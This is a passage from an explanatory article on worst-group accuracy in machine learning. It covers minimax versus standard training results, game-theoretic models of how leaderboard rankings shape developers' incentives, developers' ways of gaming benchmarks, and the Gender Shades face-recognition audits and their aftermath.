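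The size of the gain depends on the data, as two collections of chest X-rays show. In both, the task was to predict whether anything was wrong with the patient. On CheXpert, the best algorithm raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. On MIMIC-CXR, no algorithm beat standard training's 68.6% by more than 0.1 percentage points. One difference is that the smallest group made up 0.3% of the training images in CheXpert and 2.6% in MIMIC-CXR. These experiments used no group labels, so algorithms that needed groups treated each class as a group. With group labels for the training data, methods such as group DRO did considerably better.

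### Demographic groups

Comparisons on demographic groups have been less encouraging. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used three databases of patient records, the largest with 212,140 patients, to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Standard training left clear gaps. For deaths in the largest database, the AUC was 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44 but 0.73 for those aged 75 to 89.

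Pfohl and colleagues tried to close such gaps by training separate models for each group, balancing the sampling, using several versions of minimax training, and selecting models by their worst-group performance. With few exceptions, these methods did no better than standard training on all the data, either overall or for any single group. They concluded that improving results for a particular group may require data from more patients in that group, or more informative measurements of them.

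Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, reached a similar result for medical images. They trained over 7,000 models with 11 algorithms on ten datasets, with groups based on age, sex, race or skin type. No algorithm had a significantly better worst-group AUC than standard training. SWAD, which had the best average rank, doesn't use group labels. It looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the loss, which tends to help a model with unfamiliar data. Ten datasets, one with only 110 brain scans, are too few to rule out modest gains, but the results do rule out large, reliable gains from any of these algorithms.

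*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model on eight tabular datasets, such as census and credit records, using over 340,000 configurations. Each dataset had four groups, for example combinations of race and sex. Models built from many decision trees, which sort people using a series of yes-or-no tests, matched or beat the methods designed for fairness or robustness, both for the worst group and on average, though the tree models were trained only for average performance. They also took much less computing time. About 12,000 configurations of one tree model took one day on a single processor, while 3,250 runs of a robust method took 58 days of GPU time.

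That comparison shows that a developer with tabular data may help the worst-off group more by choosing a better type of model than by choosing a different training objective. It doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the minimax methods used neural networks, which often do worse than tree-based models on this kind of data.

### When average-loss training is already minimax

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, proved a theorem that helps to explain these results. Average-loss and minimax training reach the same worst-group loss on the training data if two conditions hold:

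1. The model can work out which group each example belongs to from the information it receives.
2. The model is flexible enough to use one rule for one group and a different rule for another.

Suppose average-loss training produces a model *f* with a loss of 0.4 for group B, and another model *g* has a loss of 0.3 for the same group. By the two conditions, a third model can recognize members of group B, use *g* for them and use *f* for everyone else. If group B is a share *p* of the data, this model's average loss is 0.1*p* lower than *f*'s. But *f* has the lowest possible average loss, so no such *g* can exist, however small *p* is. Average-loss training therefore gives every group the lowest loss it could have, and no minimax method can lower the worst group's loss further.

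The first condition fails when the groups depend on the correct answer. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and 10 of them will die. If the groups are survivors and non-survivors, predicting that everyone survives gives the highest overall accuracy but a worst-group accuracy of zero. A model that predicts by coin toss gets half of each group right, so minimax training would favor it. The average-loss model can't treat the groups differently because identifying a patient's group is the same task as predicting the outcome. Martinez and colleagues' large gain for intensive-care patients came from groups of this kind.

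The second condition fails for a model that is too simple. Suppose people in group A repay a loan if they earn over $50,000, and people in group B if they earn over $30,000. A decision tree only one split deep can't use both group and income. If group A is much larger, average-loss training will set the cutoff at $50,000 and wrongly reject everyone in group B who earns between the two amounts. A tree two splits deep can split by group first and then apply the right cutoff to each, which removes the conflict between the groups.

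Singh and colleagues tested the theorem on 36 tabular datasets, with group membership as an input to the model. For all five model types, they found with statistical significance that standard training's worst-group accuracy on new data was no more than one point below that of minimax training. On the training data, they could confirm that the two methods were within a point of each other for trees with a maximum depth of four or eight, but not two. Poorly performing minimax training may explain part of the result, since the minimax neural networks had unexpectedly low accuracy.

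The theorem concerns training data. A model can have equal results across groups in that data and still perform badly for new users, as the large networks that memorized the celebrity photographs did. The theorem also assumes that the training data represent the people who will use the model.

### Comparisons since 2025

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer another reason why the same method can succeed in one study and fail in the next. They trained 306 models, with either standard training or one of four methods that use group labels, and varied the groups given to those methods. Some choices of groups led to much better results than standard training, and others led to worse results.

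One of their experiments used chest X-rays, where a model could take the shortcut of diagnosing fluid around the lungs from a pacemaker. The shortcut gave the right answer for 95% of the training images of one sex and 80% of the other. A developer who saw unequal accuracy for men and women might reweight the data by sex. But the shortcut would still work at least 80% of the time in any mixture of the two sexes, so the model would keep using it. Reweighting the combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis can bring the figure down to 50%, where the shortcut is useless. Reweighting by the groups a benchmark reports is therefore not always the best way to improve results for those groups.

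Mussard and colleagues used their restyled photographs, with up to 144 groups, to repeat Idrissi and colleagues' comparison of seven methods. Simple balancing again performed about as well as more complicated methods. When the small groups had very few examples, discarding data sometimes beat the other methods by a wide margin. As the number of groups grew, standard training caught up on most datasets. With 144 groups, none of the methods that train without group labels significantly beat it on any of the eight datasets.

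Mussard and colleagues suggest that a model trained on each subject in more styles is less likely to rely on style. That is plausible, but on the hardest datasets the worst-group scores were so close to zero that no method was clearly better than the others.

Neither study tested large general-purpose models, and researchers who propose new methods still rely on the older datasets. For instance, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs with ResNet-50, a network design from 2015. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on images rose consistently when a network was first trained on a larger and more varied set of images. This is indirect evidence that newer models may need special training less often.

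### Group labels for choosing a model

Training produces many candidate models, because developers try different settings and can stop each run at different points. Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing among these models by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Their figures can be combined to separate how much group labels help in training from how much they help in choosing a model.

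| Mean worst-group accuracy on four datasets | Model chosen by average accuracy | Model chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training (no group labels) | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| Group DRO (group labels) | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Using group labels only to choose a model raises worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points, compared with 7.7 points for using them only in training. Choosing helps more because candidates can have similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy, like models X and Y in the first example. A developer who looks only at the average will pick X, even if training also produced Y. With several of the methods, worst-group accuracy also peaked early and then declined, so developers needed group labels to know when to stop training.

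Labels for choosing are cheaper, too. The celebrity photographs have 162,770 training images but only 19,867 for validation.

Choosing a model by its worst-group performance doesn't always improve that performance. In the medical-imaging comparison by Zong and colleagues, it brought a significant gain for standard training, with no significant loss in overall AUC. But when Pfohl and colleagues used worst-group AUC to choose a model for predicting hospital deaths, overall AUC rose slightly and worst-group AUC didn't. Choosing this way can't help if all the candidate models perform about equally well on the worst group.

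Group labels for validation can therefore produce much of the improvement without a new training method, which is a good reason for a benchmark to supply them. But the published scores may then be too optimistic for a developer whose own data have no such labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose every method's final model by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. A leaderboard should state whether each entry used group labels for training, only for choosing the final model, or not at all, as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* does for the methods it compares.

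Developers without group labels can sometimes use class labels instead. Yang and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the worst-predicted class was highest, and across six datasets worst-group accuracy averaged 1.8 points below its level at the best possible stopping point. When they stopped by average accuracy, it was 15.0 points below. Using class labels works when the worst-off group is part of a badly predicted class, such as blond men among blond people. It would miss a group that makes up a small part of every class, even if the model predicted that group badly in all of them.

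### Whether the two scores move together

Adding a worst-group column changes a benchmark's rankings only if average and worst-group accuracy order models differently. On tabular data, the two orders are fairly similar. Gardner and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two scores across configurations, separately for each dataset and algorithm, and found a median of 0.87.

Even a correlation that high leaves room for many reversals. If both scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, two randomly chosen models have the same order on both with probability

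1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 84% for ρ = 0.87. About one pair in six is therefore in a different order.

Reversals should be more common near the top of a leaderboard. Gardner and colleagues' figure covers a wide range of settings, and bad settings lower both scores, which raises the correlation. Suppose the average accuracies of the leading models vary only *k* times as much as those of all models, and the relationship between the scores is otherwise the same. The correlation among the leaders is then

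*k*ρ / √(1 − ρ² + *k*²ρ²).

With *k* = 1/4 this is about 0.40, and 37% of pairs are in a different order. A worst-group column could then change many of the top rankings even though the overall correlation is high.

The link is even weaker where models can take shortcuts. The loss averaged 15.0 points in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but it ranged from 1.9 points on photographs of cats and dogs to 30.9 on CheXpert. Average accuracy is a good guide to worst-group accuracy on the first dataset but a very poor one on the second. Yang and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy rose in step with accuracy on a test set that weights every group equally. An equal-weighted average may therefore provide much of the same information as a worst-group column, and it is less sensitive to chance.

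Raising worst-group accuracy can lower precision. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision on several datasets. In an invented example with two groups, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the rest are healthy. One model detects 60 of the ill patients and raises 45 false alarms, so its worst-group accuracy is 60% and its precision is 60/105, or 57%. Another detects 85 and raises 135 false alarms, which gives it a worst-group accuracy of 85% but a precision of only 39%. A worst-group column would make the second model look better without showing that most of its alarms are false.

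There is little evidence on recent large models because developers rarely publish results by group. In Anthropic's February 2026 results on Global MMLU, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ranked in the same order by average score and by lowest language score, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro differed only in their worst gap. Two pairs of models are too few to estimate how often adding a worst-group column would change the ranking.

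## How a worst-group ranking would change developers' incentives

A leaderboard changes models only if developers gain something by climbing it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky study this in terms of utility. They treat both the people who use language models and the leaderboard itself as consumers so that they can compare the two, though they admit this is an unorthodox way to describe something inanimate.

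### Rank and usefulness

In their account, a leaderboard's utility depends only on rank. A gain in accuracy counts only if the model overtakes another one, so a graph of utility against accuracy looks like a staircase. For users the graph is a smooth curve, because any gain in accuracy is worth something to them. Users also care about a model's size, speed, energy use and fairness. Suppose a very simple model scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and the best large model 92%. A small, cheap model with 85% would suit many users, but it wouldn't come first, so the leaderboard gives developers little reason to build it.

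Developers build some small models even when leaderboards don't reward them for it. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller than the model it imitates and keeps 97% of its language understanding. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky attribute this to the money small models save. A similar motive might lead developers to serve a group with many paying customers well, whatever the leaderboard measures, but it would give them less reason to serve a small or poor group well.

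Users could apply Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proposed weights to group scores, and filter out models that miss some requirement. If a user gives group B's accuracy a weight of *w* and group A's a weight of 1 − *w*, Y ranks above X when 25*w* > 4(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above about 14%. For users who don't want to set weights, a leaderboard could estimate the weights by asking what people would pay for a faster model, or by recording which models they use.

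The argument about rank doesn't support the prediction that reporting the worst-off group's score would lead developers to raise it. Unless the ranking rule also changes, the incentive has to come from users who read the extra column and choose differently.

### What a budget buys

Suppose X's developer can afford to raise accuracy by 2 points for group A or by 10 points for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Minimum |
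|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X now | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 60% |
| Budget spent on A | 97% | 60% | 93.3% | 60% |
| Budget spent on B | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 70% |

Spending on group A raises the average by 1.8 points and spending on group B raises it by 1.0, so a developer who wants a higher average chooses A. They would choose B only if the same money raised B's score by more than 18 points. A developer who wants a higher minimum chooses B, because improving A's score doesn't raise the minimum.

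But a higher minimum doesn't always bring a higher rank. If the next rival is Y, with a minimum of 85%, X is still behind it after rising from 60% to 70%. Overtaking Y takes a gain of more than 25 points, which would cost at least two and a half budgets and probably more, because later gains tend to cost more. A developer who cares only about rank and can't afford this has no reason to spend anything on group B, although ten more right answers in every hundred would matter to the people in it. Ranking by average has the same flaw, since the extra 1.8 points wouldn't move X past Z, which has an average of 97.1%.

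Y's developer, the leader, also has weak incentives. It could let group B's accuracy fall from 85% to 61% and still rank above X. It could also let group A's accuracy fall from 91% to 85% without changing Y's score.

The reward is even smaller when several groups are badly served. If X also had a group C at 62%, raising B by 10 points would raise the minimum by only 2. On a test with dozens of languages, a developer may have to improve many of them before the published number moves much.

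### A race with no stable outcome

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this competition as a game between a benchmark's designer and several developers. Each developer *i* has a model with an underlying capability θᵢ, which the developers know and the designer doesn't. The designer moves first and decides how much training on the benchmark's task, Δ, to give every submitted model before testing it. Each developer then chooses an amount eᵢ of extra training for the benchmark. The model's score is v(θᵢ, Δ + eᵢ), and the developer's utility is

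Uᵢ = R(rank of model *i*) − c(eᵢ),

where R is the reward for a rank and c is the cost of the extra training. On an ordinary leaderboard, Δ is zero.

Suppose two developers compete, first place is worth 60 more than second, and the weaker model can narrowly overtake the stronger one at a cost of 10. If neither spends anything, the weaker model's developer gains by spending 10. The other developer then spends a little to retake the lead, and both keep raising their spending until the weaker model's developer would have to pay more than 60 and gives up. The leader no longer needs the extra training, so it cuts its spending to zero, and its rival can again overtake it for 10.

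A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Chen and colleagues prove that if this game has one, no developer does any extra training and the ranking matches the models' capabilities. An equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbors in the ranking, overtaking takes at least as much effort as the higher rank is worth. They conclude that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium, which is plausible for benchmarks where the leading models are nearly tied. The proof covers only cases where each developer picks one level of effort rather than choosing among levels at random.

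Chen and colleagues' remedy is to set Δ above zero, so that every model gets the same training before the test. Further training then helps less, because the shared training has already produced the easy gains. They trained five Qwen2.5 language models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, using size as a stand-in for capability. Without the shared training, 18 extra steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing it would take at least 384,668 extra steps, but this is only a rough estimate because it extends fitted curves far beyond the training runs.

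Separate evidence indicates that equal preparation makes rankings more reliable. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that model rankings were much more consistent across benchmarks when every model first received the same training for each benchmark.

Chen and colleagues don't study group scores, so applying their results to a worst-group ranking is an inference. Their proof covers a model with several capabilities only if the benchmark combines them with fixed weights, whereas the minimum puts all the weight on whichever group currently scores lowest. Developers could also overtake a rival with little extra training more often, since they can aim all of it at one small group. On the other hand, models that are close on the average may be far apart on the minimum, as X and Y are, and overtaking then takes a lot of training.

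The remedy would also work poorly for a worst-group ranking. The designer would need training examples from every group, and the groups with the lowest accuracy often have the fewest. Even with enough examples, the published score would describe the model after the designer had trained it for group B, whereas people in group B use the model as the developer released it. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend testing models directly to find out how ready they are for use.

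### Useful and useless effort

Some of the extra training that a worst-group ranking would prompt would serve the ranking's purpose, although Chen and colleagues treat all extra training for a benchmark as waste. A company that collects Yoruba recordings only to move up the ranking still improves its product for Yoruba speakers, so competition of that kind needs no remedy.

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) distinguish two kinds of effort in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*. Creative effort improves a model in the way the contest's host wants, and it achieves more when the contestant is more skilled. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings, raises the score without special skill. They define benchmark hacking by comparing a contestant's choices in a contest with what the same person would do without rivals. In their model, contestants below some level of skill always put too much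 into mechanistic effort when they face rivals, while those above it do not.

The researchers tested parts of the model on nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques. Highly skilled contestants put in about 50% more creative effort than the others and about the same mechanistic effort. That fits the model but doesn't show that competition caused the hacking, because the researchers couldn't observe the same people working without rivals.

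Qiu and colleagues recommend concentrating rewards on the top places, which increases creative effort in their model. Chen and colleagues' result supports the opposite advice, because a large reward for moving up one place makes overtaking more likely to be worthwhile. The advice differs because only the contestants in Qiu and colleagues' model can win by doing something useful. Whether large rewards for a high worst-group score would help therefore depends on whether real improvement is the easiest way to get one.

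### Training on the listed groups

It is often easier to train on the test itself. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compare a benchmark with many tasks to an election. The tasks are voters, the models are candidates, and training on a task's test data is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up. They calculate how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it. They do this for two benchmarks, MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks.

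| Ranking rule | MMLU subjects needed, median of 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed, median of 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate, the average share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, was the hardest to rig. Finding the best set of tasks for rigging it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. This offers little protection in practice, because Gordienko and colleagues solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

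Another weakness of win rates is that they depend on which models are on the leaderboard. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes how a developer can enter an extra model that loses to its main model but beats a rival. The main model gains a win and the rival takes a loss, though neither has changed. This doesn't work when models are ranked by their minimum, because a model's lowest accuracy doesn't depend on the other models listed.

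Gordienko and colleagues don't analyze minimum group accuracy, but their approach extends to it easily. To rank first, a model must reach the highest minimum of any rival in every group. The developer needs to train only on the groups where the model is below that level. Suppose a test has ten groups of equal size, and a model has 78% accuracy in nine of them and 60% in the tenth.

| Strongest rival | Groups to train on, ranking by average | Groups to train on, ranking by minimum |
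|---|---|---|
| 80% in all ten groups | 1 | 10 |
| 95% in nine groups, 65% in the tenth | 7 | 1 |

A worst-group ranking is hard to rig when some rival serves every group fairly well, and very easy to rig when every rival has a weak group of its own. Published results resemble the second case, because even strong models do much worse on some groups.

The risk of getting caught may deter developers from training on benchmark data. *Gaperon* (2025) models this contamination as a game in which each developer gains by contaminating more than the others but pays for the training and risks a penalty. Suppose full contamination gains a developer 10 if the others abstain, costs 3, and carries a 20% risk of a penalty of 20. The expected profit is then 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. If every developer contaminates fully, the advantages cancel out and each expects to lose 7. Raising the risk of detection to 40% makes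 contamination unprofitable even if the others abstain. Group B has only 100 test items, so copies of them may be hard to find in a huge training set, although a sudden jump in one group's score might attract attention.

### Groups missing from the list

A developer can also neglect groups that the benchmark doesn't test, without breaking any rule. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem for tasks in *Strategic Evaluation*, where a task can be a test in one language. In their setup, an evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer knows of others and trains its model to score as high as possible.

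They prove that if the evaluator always scores models on a fixed, published list that leaves out some tasks, there are cases where the developer's best choice is not the best model for society. Keeping the list secret can help. Suppose the evaluator draws one task at random and scores the model on it alone. The developer then does best by maximizing its expected score over all the tasks it thinks might come up, including some the evaluator has never heard of. The loss to society is at most

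4B × (the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance),

where B is the most that a task's score can vary between models. The distance is zero when the developer expects each task with a probability equal to its share of real use.

Keeping the list of tested groups secret relies on the developer overestimating which groups the evaluator can test. If a company knows that the evaluator has no Yoruba speakers, the secrecy gives it no reason to work on Yoruba.

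Secrecy also becomes less effective as the evaluator reveals more tasks. Suppose the evaluator reveals *k* of *N* tasks in each round. After *t* rounds, the upper limit on the loss is proportional to *kt*/(*kt* + *N*). With 400 tasks, this limit reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds if the evaluator reveals 4 tasks per round, and 44% if it reveals 32. Drawing fewer tasks per round keeps more of them secret but makes each score noisier.

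The evaluator can recover by finding what the list lacks and adding it, for example by reading users' complaints or checking which languages the list covers. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The questions drew on eight skills, and the evaluator knew only the 90 questions that required no skills outside a set of four. The loss kept growing as the developer learned what to expect if the evaluator made no corrections, but it rose at first and then fell if the evaluator corrected the list. The worst results came from revealing many questions and correcting the list slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

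Developers who report their own results can also choose which groups to report. The catalog *questionable practices ml* calls it "subset hacking" when developers cut down a benchmark until their own model wins. In the earlier example of two speech recognizers, V's developer would report accuracy by age alone, because V beats W only on that grouping.

### The best of many variants

A small group's score varies a lot by chance, so a developer can raise it by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the one that scores highest. Evidence of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by users who compare two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. The researchers found that a few companies could test many versions privately and withhold the scores they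 didn't like. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers disclose that some of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Reporting only the best of many versions would raise a worst-group score much more than an average. Suppose 27 versions of model X all have true accuracies of 95% for group A and 60% for group B, and their mistakes are unrelated. The standard error is 4.9 points on group B's 100 items and 0.8 points on the average. The best of 27 scores is typically about two standard errors above the true accuracy, which adds about 10 points to the worst-group score and 1.6 to the average. Real versions of a model share many mistakes, so both gains would be smaller.

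Developers can also combine scores from different versions of a model. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks. If one company owned both X and Y, it could do the same with groups, reporting 95% for A and 85% for B, although neither model achieves both.

Singh, Nan and colleagues want leaderboards to permanently publish the score of every submitted version and to limit how many private versions can be submitted at a time, for example to three. If a company could submit only three versions in total, the gain in the example would fall from 10 points to about 4. Publishing all the scores would let readers see how unusual the best score was.

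### Comparing the defenses

Four further defenses work against different kinds of gaming.

| Defense | Training on test items | Neglecting unlisted groups | Submitting many variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden groups | Makes it harder | Helps if developers expect those groups | Little effect |
| Rotating test sets | Makes old items useless | No effect unless the groups change too | Helps if the final version faces new items |
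| Minimum threshold | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| User-set weights | No effect | No effect | Can make it worse |

Hiding groups can weaken the incentive to improve worst-group performance, a problem Truong and colleagues' theory doesn't address because their evaluator cares about average performance. If the evaluator draws group A or B with equal probability and scores the model on that group, the expected score is 88.0% for Y and 89.5% for Z. A developer would choose Z, although Y has the higher minimum. To keep the worst-group incentive, the evaluator has to draw several groups and use the lowest score. Hiding groups also prevents the people in them from looking up which model serves them best and prevents outsiders from checking the evaluation.

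Rotating test sets let the evaluator publish every group's score, because tuning a model to this month's questions won't help next month. A benchmark with many groups requires many new questions, and one with 50 groups might need about 43,000 each time. Rotation also does nothing for people outside the tested groups. Better measurement should at least reduce gaming on a leaderboard. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers (2026) find that purifying a metric can backfire in some markets but always lowers average gaming when the rewards are fixed places given out by rank.

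A minimum threshold doesn't stop any of these tricks, but it can reduce the motive for them. If every model with at least 80% accuracy in each group passes, one developer's success doesn't push another down. Once a model has passed, its developer can spend the rest of the budget on group A. The drawback is that rewards again jump at a single point. X's developer gains nothing by raising group B from 60% to 70%, and a developer whose model is just below the threshold has a strong reason to cheat. A model with a true accuracy of 76% for group B would get at least 80 of 100 items right about one time in five. With ten independent attempts, it would pass at least once about nine times in ten.

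User-set weights avoid a single contest for first place and let a user from group B give that group all the weight, but they also reveal more about the test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines how large a hidden test set must be to give accurate best scores after *k* submissions, when each developer can learn from earlier results. For a small, fixed number of criteria, which could be group scores, the required size grows with the logarithm of *k*. If users can combine many criteria with any weights, it grows with the square root of *k*. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100.

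Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with artificial submissions. For each question, a submission used the answer from one of two existing models, picked at random. The attacker kept the submissions that seemed to do well and combined them by majority vote into a final entry. When the leaderboard showed only new records for the overall score, the final entry came first on the test set but not on fresh questions in 48.5% of trials. When it showed the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, this happened in 95.2% of trials. The attack used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

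Their defense, called Frontier Ladder, releases a new set of scores only if the model is clearly better than all earlier ones under some permitted weighting, and adds a little noise to them. A leaderboard can also let users rank models by any single group but not by mixtures of groups. The requirement then reaches the square root of *k* only when there are roughly as many criteria as submissions, rather than roughly the logarithm of that number. Someone in group B could still find out that Y is the best model for them.

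## What happened when worst-group results were published

The theory of developers' incentives can be compared with a few real cases. In the best-documented one, researchers published the error rates of three companies' products for four groups of people. Within seven months, all three companies had greatly reduced their errors for the worst-served group.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a photographed face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of faces and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face one of six skin types,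 which the researchers combined into "lighter" and "darker".

| Errors, spring 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

These error rates match the overall figures only if they are the share of each group's faces that received the wrong label. Buolamwini and Gebru instead define them as 1 minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of "female" labels that were wrong. For Microsoft, 10.7% of the 566 women and 2.6% of the 704 men is about 79 mistakes, or 6.2% of all 1,270 faces, which matches the overall figure apart from rounding.

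Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but over 60% of each company's errors. Testing by sex alone or skin type alone would have understated their error rate. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women and 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but 34.5% of darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits separately to check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the differences in error rates. South Africa's portraits were similar in quality to the European ones and included both skin groups. In this set, Microsoft's software mislabeled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no errors on the other groups.

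### The re-audit

In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies a version of their paper that did not identify them. They published it with the names in February 2018, and *The New York Times* covered it. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| | Errors on darker women, 2017 | Errors on darker women, August 2018 | Reduction | Errors on everyone, August 2018 |
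|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 points | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 points | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 points | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | unknown | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | unknown | 6.6% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. The reductions in error for darker-skinned women are far too large to be chance, since the standard error for a group of about 270 is at most 3 percentage points.

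Error rates for lighter-skinned men were already below 1%, and they stayed the same or fell slightly as the companies reduced errors for darker-skinned women. Overall errors fell too, because darker-skinned women had accounted for most of them. The companies therefore never faced the kind of choice that X and Y present, where improving accuracy for group B lowers it for group A. The case shows that developers can fix a neglected problem quickly, but leaves open whether they would accept lower average accuracy to do so.

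Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test data, begun collecting more varied images and improved the classifier, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*. The company said it had cut errors for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. Raji and Buolamwini's figures imply a factor of about 14 for darker-skinned women.

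IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini independently measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the faces for which its software was at least 99% confident. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who needs an answer for every face will get an error rate closer to 16.97%.

### Whether publication caused the improvement

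The timing suggests that publishing the Gender Shades audit led the companies it named to improve their systems. All three released new versions soon afterwards, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced theirs. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit hadn't named, had error rates in August 2018 similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about how fast those two companies improved. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% then, it would have fallen by almost 19 points, more than IBM's did, even though the first study hadn't named Amazon. The two companies also weren't chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon after news that it was promoting its face recognition to the police, and Kairos because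 it had commented publicly on the first study. With three companies in one group and two in the other, any difference between the groups could also have a cause unrelated to the audit.

Even if the audit caused the improvement, the researchers did much more than add a column to a leaderboard. They named rival companies together, gave them two months' notice and got national press coverage. A developer may respond to that pressure but ignore a low worst-group score in a table that few customers read.

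The companies might also have tuned their software to this test. They didn't have the collection of portraits, but they could have rebuilt it from the information in the paper. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, used different photographs, so their results are a partial check on this. In October 2019 they tested three companies' products on 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, with 20 photographs of each person. Raji and Buolamwini's study had named Amazon by then, but no public audit had covered the third company, Clarifai.

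| Gap between best and worst group | Labeling a face as male or female | Estimating age within 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap left on the task that earlier audits had covered, but Clarifai still had a large one. On age, which those audits hadn't covered, Microsoft and Amazon were both about 29 points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for their best-served group. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test.

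The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. Age is harder to estimate than sex, so the gap between groups can be larger. The companies may also have had photographs of these celebrities in their training data. But the table rules out that public audits had made Microsoft and Amazon fairer on every task, because Clarifai had the smallest gap on age.

Raji and colleagues also question whether companies should have improved gender classification at all. Software that sorts faces into male and female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it is accurate for everyone else. In June 2020, after protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop police from using their products, at least for a time. Accuracy tables do not show these decisions, which may have mattered more to darker-skinned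 people than the accuracy gains.

### NIST's tables for face recognition

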